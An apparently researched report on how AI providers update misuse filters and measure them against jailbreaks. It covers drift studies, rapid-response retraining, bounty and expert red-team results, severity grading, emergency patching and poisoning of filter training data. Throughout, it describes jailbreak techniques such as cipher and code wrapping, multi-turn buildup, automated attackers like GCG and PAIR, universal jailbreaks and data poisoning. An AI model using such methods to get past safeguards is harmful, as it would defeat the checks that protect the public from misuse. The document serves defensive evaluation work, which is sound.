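Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with a new base model and a revised cybersecurity filter. The revised filter follows the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, with a probe as its first stage. Anthropic trained it mainly on long automated tasks, because it believes widespread abuse depends on them.

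In its announcement, Anthropic says that the safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". It also says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect an average of around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The second claim is more cautious because it covers all interventions, including correct ones.

Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not supposed to do. Blocking such a request was correct under the old policy but would be a false positive under the new one. Allowing these requests therefore lowers the count without making the filter any better at classifying requests. Anthropic kept the block on searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, because people who work without the source code are more often attackers.

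The 85% figure for biology also changed meaning between announcements. In August, it referred to biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two could be nearly the same if most of the fallbacks came from such requests, but an operator tracking a filter over time should keep one definition.

The September system card has better evidence about filter errors than the August announcement, at least for cybersecurity. To look for over-blocking, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable of causing harm.

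Anthropic also measured how many harmful examples the filter caught. Fable 5.1's filter "fully saturated" this test, meaning it could not score higher. In a separate test with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. These results make it less likely that the drop in interventions came mainly from letting harmful requests through. However, a saturated test can't detect a small decline on harder examples, and both tests were Anthropic's own.

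The table compares what the company published about the filter updates.

| Update | Effect on harmless requests | Effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, July 1 | More flags on coding and debugging, no figure | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked |
| Biology, August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Filter "generally" still triggers, no figure |
| Cybersecurity, September 1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, partly from a looser policy | Top score on a stored test, and similar robustness to an automated attacker |

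In July and August, Anthropic gave a number for the error it was trying to reduce but described the other error only in general terms. Companies have an incentive to report errors this way.

Anthropic changed the base model at the same time as the filters, which makes the September results harder to interpret. Without filters or added instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful single requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. With the instructions from Anthropic's own chat app, both models scored about 99.5%. The test covered 16 policy areas, many of them outside the cybersecurity and biology filters, and Anthropic graded it strictly. Even so, a developer who used the model without those instructions got a looser cybersecurity policy and a base model somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests.

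Developers had complained about the interventions for months. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. The September release was consistent with that, but paddo argued in a post that Fable 5.1's filters were still lowering its score on coding tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In the same post, paddo noted that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model.

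On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for some blocked requests. A developer can now lose money as well as time to a false positive, so the number of blocks alone no longer measures the burden on customers. A company could halve its wrongful blocks and still leave some customers worse off if it started charging for the rest.

### Models held back for better filters

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Some launches had already been delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

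The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the training of the next model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the training delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The release pause depends on the filters, and the passage that CyberScoop quotes gives no end date for it. The passage also gives no acceptable error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far the filters fall short.

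In June, Anthropic had dealt with an imprecise filter by releasing the model and blocking almost a whole subject. The company may have found that this solution doesn't work for more capable models. As the possible harm *H* grows, the cut-off *C* / (*C* + *H*) approaches zero and the filter has to block nearly everything in a dangerous subject. That is tolerable for professional virology, which few customers need, but would be much harder to accept for programming, where harmless debugging and preparation for an attack can look alike. A larger margin also does little to stop a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look entirely ordinary.

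In the summer, developers had mostly complained that the filters blocked too much. By November, Anthropic also faced critics who thought it was moving too fast. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and better filters would not meet that demand. The pause on releases addresses a narrower concern, that a public model might help someone carry out an attack.

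According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. Adding staff may shorten the pause, but it won't settle who decides when the filters are ready. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He wants laws that require independent testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic has already given such access to outside organizations, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. If these organizations can run the old and new filters on the same requests and publish both error rates, customers will have a better basis for judging the next release than they had in August.

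## Keeping up with new jailbreaks by updating the filter

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters roughly once a month in the summer of 2026. A fixed filter becomes less accurate as users and attackers change what they send, which is called drift. Whether monthly changes are frequent enough depends on how fast drift happens, and most public collections of jailbreaks can't show this because they have no dates.

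### How fast a fixed filter goes out of date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents a dated collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, covering February to December 2023. The harmless queries come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from sites such as Reddit and Discord and were checked by hand. The other 3,000 are a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks from the site for each day. About half of the draws favoured those with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might follow.

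The researchers trained a filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

That increase is large but slow, about 0.14 percentage points a week. It might be faster in real life. The 3,000 simulated prompts use only 76 different jailbreaks, so fewer than two new ones appeared in an average week, and old ones stayed in circulation as long as they had votes. Real attackers would probably drop a jailbreak soon after it stopped working.

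### Retraining on the filter's own labels

Keeping a filter current normally takes new labels, but paying people to label every request is too expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-labelling instead. Each week, the filter labelled the new requests. The researchers then added them to the training data, treating every label as correct, and retrained the filter.

| Training | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
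|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the filter's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a 0.1% false positive rate, self-labelling reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from about 4% to 0.3%, the same rate as with human labelling. Retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. In the last month of data, both schedules caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the unchanged filter caught 94.5%.

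A filter can keep up with a gradually changing jailbreak by training on its own labels, as long as it still flags the new wording each time it is retrained. Suppose it flags anything that scores above 0.5, and a jailbreak scores 0.9. People keep rewording the jailbreak, which lowers its score by 0.1 each week. After one week the new wording scores 0.8, so the filter still labels it correctly, and training on it brings the score back up to 0.9. Without retraining, the jailbreak would get through after about four weeks.

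A completely new kind of attack might score 0.1 on its first day, so the filter would label it harmless. The next version would be trained on that wrong label, so retraining more often would not help.

Self-labelling also depends on good labels at the start. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained filter could no longer reach a 0.1% false positive rate. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly, 95.6% when retrained monthly, and 95.5% when retrained every two months, which was no better than never retraining. At a 1% false positive rate, all three schedules did worse than never retraining. With human labels, the filter caught at least 99.6% on every schedule. The researchers ran these comparisons only once, so differences of about a percentage point could be chance, but the gap between human labels and self-labels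 widened as the intervals grew.

Two cheaper ways of retraining made the filter worse. Using only the half of the data that the filter classified with the least confidence lowered the catch rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the filter that was never retrained. Retraining only the last layer on the filter's own labels lowered its performance from 96.4% to 95.6%. An operator who wants to save money is probably better off paying for a full month of human labels and then retraining monthly on all the data.

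### Finding attacks by what they do

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, to detect attacks that are new to the filter. It tests whether a jailbreak works, regardless of its wording. If the base model gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the request into the jailbreak and the harmful question inside it. The system then puts ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, into the same jailbreak and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system treats the original prompt as a universal jailbreak.

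The researchers tested both methods on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that automatically search for text that breaks a model's safeguards. The collection contained no prompts from either program. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the self-trained filter caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN, while active monitoring caught 79% and 51%, respectively. If the filter had continued to label its own training data, it would have added about nine in ten of these attacks as harmless examples.

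Active monitoring has a false positive rate of 1%, which is too high for blocking requests or labelling training data automatically. A service with a million requests a day would get about 10,000 false alarms. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts. Since the method separates the jailbreak from the question, analysts could group alarms that share a jailbreak and read one from each group. But the method starts only after the base model has given a harmful answer, and it misses jailbreaks that work for just one question.

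The study's data is also three years old, and every attack fits into a single message. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the filter or adapt to it. Someone who studies the filter can find a wording it misses much faster than popular jailbreaks change on a website, so operators should treat 0.14 points a week as the drift from ordinary copying and rewording, not from a determined attacker.

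### Updating from a single example

The filter in the self-labelling study received no feedback on its mistakes. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies what a developer can do after noticing a mistake. People had broken some of the best published defences within hours of their release, so the paper proposes watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking each family of them, instead of trying to build a filter that stops every jailbreak.

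One example of a jailbreak is too little to train a filter on, so the researchers had a language model write more. The model summarized how the observed jailbreak worked, then wrote a prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts for each type of attack.

They tested six types. One hid the request in a Python script or a table, another wrote it in a simple cipher, and a third led up to it over several messages. For each type they also kept back a variant that the filter never saw in training. The cipher attack, for example, switched to Morse code. They compared five ways of using the examples:

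- fine-tuning the filter, Llama Guard 2
- writing text patterns that match the attack
- training a small classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the filter similar attacks along with each request
- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each type of attack, familiar attacks succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unseen variants less than 1/15 as often. When the researchers trained on the observed jailbreaks alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the familiar and unseen versions. Adding the examples generated in 1,000 attempts at writing variants reduced this to about 1.3%. Text patterns also worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on unseen variants.

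After fine-tuning, the filter refused only slightly more harmless WildChat queries, partly because the researchers reset its threshold. They had also trained it on other WildChat queries, which the original Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen, so an operator whose traffic differs from WildChat may see a larger rise in refusals of harmless queries.

These results are strong for attacks related to one already found, but they don't show that the filter would catch a seventh type. Peng and colleagues also point out that a quick repair does little good if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage. It helps more when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the developer has time to notice.

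Sangfor's production system does something similar within about a day. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the safety argument for an imaginary developer includes adding newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updating its filters and model every 24 hours.

### Updating when something looks unusual

Both Sangfor and Peng and colleagues need somebody to confirm the attack first. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to remove that step. Their filter, built on the small language model GPT-2, measures how far each request is from its training data:

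*d*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers the filter uses to represent the request, *μ* is the average of these lists for one class of training examples, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The system calculates the request's distance to both the safe and the unsafe examples and keeps the smaller one. If that distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training examples, the system treats the request as a new kind of attack and trains on it.

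Yang and colleagues tested ten types of jailbreak, including role play, ciphers and translation into Zulu. The trigger caught about 95% of the attack prompts. Judging from its reported precision, it also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The filter then trained on one prompt at a time and typically reached its best catch rate after two, though the hardest attack took 38. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85.

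But the researchers trained these updates only on real attacks, leaving out the harmless prompts that the trigger had flagged by mistake. A live service would have to remove those prompts before training, or it would teach the filter to block them. The tests also included no harmless requests in Zulu or in code, so a filter that had learned to block everything in Zulu would have got a perfect score. Karne's filter learned a similar shortcut, treating indirect wording as harmful when only the harmful examples used it.

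AdaptiveGuard's larger weakness is that harmful requests in ordinary wording never start an update, as Ming and colleagues found with false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice. Its F1 scores on those two threats stayed at 18.80 and 70.05, while Sangfor's filter scored about 99 on each after retraining. On Sangfor's four other new threats, AdaptiveGuard marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. Ming and colleagues trained it on all of those examples anyway, and it still scored lower than Sangfor's filter. They were testing a competitor to their own system, but the missed updates follow from AdaptiveGuard's trigger, which measures only how far a request is from the training data.

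A trigger can also be based on several prompts together. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any known attack method explains a stream of attack prompts. For each known method, the detector calculates *p*, roughly the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt. It then averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts. If the average is high for every known method three times in a row, the detector raises an alarm. It needs at least 12 prompts from a new method to judge that method without interference from earlier prompts.

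The detector found 45.8% of unseen methods, and a version that accumulates evidence from the whole stream found 64.8%. With either version added, an existing defence caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would have worked. But the method needs access to the base model's activations, and somebody has to separate the attack prompts from ordinary traffic first. After an alarm, it sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review, so one false alarm could affect a user for a long time.

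### Updating stored knowledge

A filter can also adapt to new attacks without changes to its weights. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and typical answers from jailbroken models. A language model checks each request against the first two and each answer against the third. The system searches the web for new material at an interval the operator chooses, such as a week or a month. It also stores any attack that the input check misses but the output check catches.

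With a full set of material, GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, while Llama Guard 4 caught 72.0%. When GuardrailAgent started with no material and learned only from its own output check, its input check improved from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. An operator could undo a bad update by deleting an entry, which is much easier than removing a mistake from a filter's weights.

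The system learns fastest when attackers reuse the same text. It caught nearly all attacks based on a fixed template after a few examples. It did less well on TAP and PAIR, two methods in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the attack works. Even with all its material, it caught 70% to 91% of those attacks, depending on the base model.

Its feedback also has a gap similar to the one in self-labelling. The output check caught only 15.9% of the jailbreaks that got past the input check and produced harmful answers. The system would learn nothing from the rest.

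Running it on all traffic would be hard to justify. It blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Checking an allowed request took about 10 seconds and cost about $0.009. At a million requests a day, that would mean roughly 16,000 wrongful blocks and $9,000 in costs each day. It makes more sense as a second check on the few requests that a faster filter flags.

### Choosing an interval and a trigger

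Updating the filter more often catches more attacks, but each update takes work and can introduce new mistakes. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) look for the retraining schedule with the lowest combined cost of retraining and errors over a period. They warn that if retraining is expensive, a system that retrains whenever it detects drift will retrain far too often.

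If drift is steady, the calculation is short. Let *c* be the cost of one update, expressed as the number of missed harmful requests that would be equally bad. Without updates, the number of misses per week grows by *g* every week. If the operator updates every *T* weeks, and each update removes the accumulated drift, the average weekly cost is

*c* / *T* + *gT* / 2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c* / *g*).

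Suppose the tutoring service gets 700 harmful requests a week and drift adds 0.14 percentage points to its miss rate every week, as in the 2023 data. Then *g* is about 1. If an update is as bad as 50 missed requests, *c* is 50 and the best interval is about ten weeks. If drift is four times as fast, the best interval is five weeks. If missed requests are 100 times as harmful, *c* falls to 0.5 and the service should update every week. Because the formula takes a square root, a rough estimate of drift is good enough. The estimate of *c* should include the lessons that the new version will wrongly block, as well as the work of updating.

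Drift is rarely this steady, as older areas of computer security show. *McNdroid* (2026) tested Android malware detectors trained on samples from 2013 and found that they did not always do worse on later years than on earlier ones. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors of the web addresses that malware generates to contact its owners. Models trained on data from 2023 started with low error rates but became much worse within one or two years, so the gains from yearly retraining were short-lived.

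The service should therefore measure its own drift. Every month it could collect 300 confirmed jailbreaks from recent traffic and run them through both the current filter and the one from three months earlier. If each misses about 3, drift is slow and the service can update less often. If the old filter misses 15 and the current one misses 3, the updates are working. If both miss 15, the updates aren't covering the new attacks, and the service needs better examples more than it needs more frequent updates.

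*Beyond AUROC* (2026) notes that a threshold chosen on one set of harmless prompts may not keep the same false positive rate when those prompts change. Students ask different questions in exam season than in September, so the service should check its threshold on recent harmless prompts every month.

Updating a filter on a fixed schedule is a poor defence against sudden attacks. When a jailbreak appears at a random time, the next update is on average half an interval away, or about two weeks on a monthly schedule. The time it takes to train the filter may matter less than the time it takes to notice the attack. If an attack goes unnoticed for three weeks, cutting the repair time from three days to one shortens the total exposure only from 24 days to 22.

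How long a developer can acceptably leave a jailbreak unfixed depends on how long it takes to do harm with it. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all of a model's safeguards, but the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit because a novice needs a long time to carry out a large attack. The hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month, well before then. The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

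The tutoring service could combine a regular update about every ten weeks with these triggers:

| What the service notices | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A confirmed jailbreak that gives detailed, dangerous help | Start a repair at once and restrict the affected feature until the repair is ready |
| An alarm from active monitoring, or a group of requests unlike the training data | Have a person read examples the same day, then generate variants if the attack is real |
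| A report of harmful requests in ordinary wording | Treat the report as a possible new category of harm, because a detector of unusual text won't find more cases |
| Too many recent harmless prompts above the threshold | Reset the threshold, and retrain only if the catch rate then falls too far |
| A three-month-old filter that misses far more than the current one | Keep the schedule, or shorten it if the current filter's misses are rising too |

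## Judging how the filter holds against attackers who adapt to it

Ordinary drift is slow because most people who use a jailbreak copy it from someone else. A determined attacker can try a wording on the live service, see whether it works, and change it if it doesn't. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 have a 95% chance. The attacker also learns from failures, so later attempts will probably be better.

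A test on stored jailbreaks doesn't measure how well the filter holds against attackers who adapt, because it sends each prompt once without revising it in response to the filter's verdict. According to Anthropic, the first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. When the company challenged people to break the system, someone still found a universal jailbreak.

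### A fixed toolkit against experts

Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 gave very different results. In one, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, attacked four companies' models with a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost $58. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

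According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, human experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of their testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks worked throughout long automated tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

Unlike real attackers, the institute's testers could read the filter's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw its verdict on every attempt. OpenAI also worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch. Even so, an operator who had only the toolkit's result would have been too confident. FAR.AI itself warns that an expert who learns from each attempt can find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models.

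Fixing one jailbreak is little evidence that a filter will stop others. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite its safeguards. After further work on the safeguards, it completed none, but that result applies only to that jailbreak. AISI expects more testing to uncover jailbreaks similar to those it reported.

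### Paying people to break the filter

A fair test needs skilled attackers, enough time for them to learn how the filter behaves, and a reward large enough to keep them trying after many failures. Anthropic has run several such tests on its constitutional classifiers.

In the first test, Sharma and colleagues gave outsiders ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype filter. Nobody found one in over 3,000 hours of attempts, but the prototype blocked too many harmless requests for everyday use. In February 2025, Anthropic put a less restrictive version online and invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got all eight answers, one with a universal jailbreak. Both the filter and the attackers had changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference. An operator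 who loosens a filter to reduce false positives should treat the new version as untested against attackers.

In later trials, Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of the system. Testers again had eight questions, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of key details, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that succeeded on more than five questions counted as high-risk, and one that succeeded on all eight counted as universal. The largest reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the trial.

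| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Probe with external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four. The last system did have the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but the counts are small. If it were no better than the first system, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the cascade, the expected number would be 1.7, and the chance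 of finding one or none would be nearly 50%. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the new design is harder to break, but decent evidence that it is no worse, which matters because it needs far less computation.

The trials differed in more than the filter. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria, and moved more of the reward to universal jailbreaks. Changes like these help testers, so they may hide some of the improvement. To compare two versions, an operator should have the same testers attack both under the same rules.

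The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the cascade needs a larger correction. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had recorded none in 569,000 attempts.

This makes hours of testing hard to interpret. If all testers were equally skilled, the rule for error-free tests would apply too, and 60 hours without a success would support a claim that a success takes more than 20 hours on average. But a thousand hours of testing by people who can't break the filter is almost no evidence of how it would hold against someone who can. The operator should report who the testers were and what access they had, along with the hours.

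### What counts as success

The definition of a universal jailbreak varies between tests. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of requests, the trials in the table required all eight answers, and OpenAI's outside testers had to succeed on multiple examples before the company checked the attack on longer tasks. The same filter could pass one of these tests and fail another. A strict definition also leaves out serious failures. Under Anthropic's rules, a jailbreak that gets full answers to five of the eight questions doesn't even count as high-risk, although an attacker may need only one of those answers.

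Testers should also measure how capable the model remains after the jailbreak, because a disguise that gets a request past the filter can also make the model's answer worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Other jailbreaks barely reduce capability, so an operator can't rely on the disguise to make answers worse. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak from OpenAI's search, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

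A retrained filter has different weaknesses, so every update needs a new round of attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran all the jailbreaks from earlier testing, which can find old weaknesses that have returned. Only new attacks can find weaknesses that the update created, and OpenAI also began a wave of these with its latest automated attackers.

### How long experts need

The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is easier to interpret than a catch rate, because it relates to the effort an attack would take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's protections against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second required a new jailbreak and took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need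 far longer.

That is a large improvement, but it covers one pair of systems and the most heavily defended subject. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The hours AISI needed to break GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in 2026 are hard to compare with these figures, because its testers had unusual access. Automation may also make hours of human work a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

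More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attacks (*R*² = 0.097, meaning the score explains about 10% of the variation in resistance). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A stronger model can be easier to attack if its filter hasn't been updated to cover the languages and codes the model can read.

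The tutoring service could use the time experts need to break a filter as a release criterion. If two skilled testers needed an average of ten hours to break the old filter but only one hour to break the new one, the service should find out why before release, even if the new filter does better on every stored test. In real use, account suspensions make attacks harder. OpenAI reviews accounts whose requests repeatedly look dangerous and can restrict or ban them, so an attacker who fails thousands of times before succeeding may need many accounts.

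### Grading a jailbreak

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release.

Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only the safety margin or some ambiguous requests, from universal ones. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, fall between the two.

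These classes leave out how easily other people could use the technique. Soon after Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes this into account. The scale adds up scores on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts |
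| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it when a narrow jailbreak reveals a severe flaw in widely used software, or when the weakness will take a long time to repair.

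The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today.

Discoverability can change much faster. A secret technique scores 0 but gets the full score on the day someone posts it, so an operator should grade a jailbreak again when it becomes public. Adding the four scores also lets secrecy offset danger, so a low grade shouldn't delay work on a dangerous secret jailbreak. The total helps an operator decide what to fix first, but it isn't a good basis for deciding what to leave unfixed.

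The scale is still developing. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a jailbreak rating system that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

### When to rush a patch

The operator should reproduce a reported jailbreak before grading it. SecurityWeek describes a public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the published outputs hadn't come from the model and that the others contained only general information from public sources. On the draft scale, such a claim would rate as no capability gain, so it would not justify an emergency change to the filter.

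For a real jailbreak, the operator has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a poorly tested patch. Suppose the patch prevents *n* harmful answers a day but blocks *m* more harmless requests than a carefully tested version would. With *H* as the cost of a harmful answer and *C* as the cost of a wrongful block, releasing it early is worthwhile if

*nH* > *mC* + *R*,

where *R* is the expected daily cost of other failures that the skipped tests would have caught.

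At the tutoring service with a million requests a day, a rushed patch that raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1% would wrongly block 500 more requests a day. The jailbreak produces five harmful answers a day. If we ignore *R*, the patch is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. Detailed instructions for an explosive clearly meet that threshold, but a rude poem probably doesn't.

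Including *R* can change the decision. If there is a 5% chance that the patch reopens an old jailbreak and allows 50 harmful answers a day, the expected increase is 2.5 harmful answers a day, half of what the patch prevents. To justify the patch, a harmful answer would then have to be more than 200 times as bad as a wrongful block. Running the stored jailbreaks through the new filter takes minutes and removes much of this risk, so it should be part of even an emergency release.

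*H* should include only the harm the jailbreak adds. For a minor jailbreak like the one behind Fable 5's June update, where weaker models give the same answers, *H* is close to zero and a rushed patch mostly harms legitimate users.

Anthropic plans to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The tutoring service needs to respond to less severe jailbreaks too, because its most likely emergencies are smaller.

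| What the service confirms | Response |
|---|---|
| The answers are wrong, public knowledge or available from weaker models | Add the case to the next regular update |
| One type of harmful answer, hard to reproduce and not public | Repair it with the full set of tests, within days |
| One type of dangerous answer, and the technique is public | Restrict that topic the same day, then release a repair after the main tests |
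| A universal jailbreak that gives expert-level, dangerous help | Restrict the service at once and release a patch within hours, after rerunning the stored jailbreaks |

A service can gain time without changing the filter's weights by restricting a topic, sending it to a safer fallback model, or using a simple text pattern that matches the reported prompt, though attackers can soon reword the prompt to avoid the pattern. Any emergency patch should have an end date, by which the service replaces it with a tested version. Otherwise the extra false positives it causes may continue long after people have forgotten the jailbreak.

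### Protecting the updates themselves

An attacker who knows that a filter learns from reports and traffic can try to get harmful requests into its training data with harmless labels. This is called data poisoning, and it could teach the next version to allow those requests. Research by AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025, suggests that poisoning may be easier than previously believed. The research covered AI models more generally, so it doesn't give a success rate for filters.

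The usual way of building an update can magnify the effect of a poisoned example. Sangfor's system turns at least 30 confirmed examples into about 4,000 training examples, so one poisoned example among 30 could influence more than 100 of them. Systems that label their own training data or store new attacks automatically are more vulnerable to poisoning, because nobody reads an example before it takes effect.

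Human confirmation is the first defence, and it should cover reports of wrongful blocks as well as jailbreaks. A report that the filter blocked a harmless question is a request to make the filter more permissive, so reviewers should check the question against the policy without relying on the sender's description of it.

Reading a random sample of the training examples finds large-scale poisoning but can miss small amounts. If 2% of the examples are poisoned, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.5% are poisoned, the chance is about 53%. In both cases, the reviewer still has to recognize the poisoned example.

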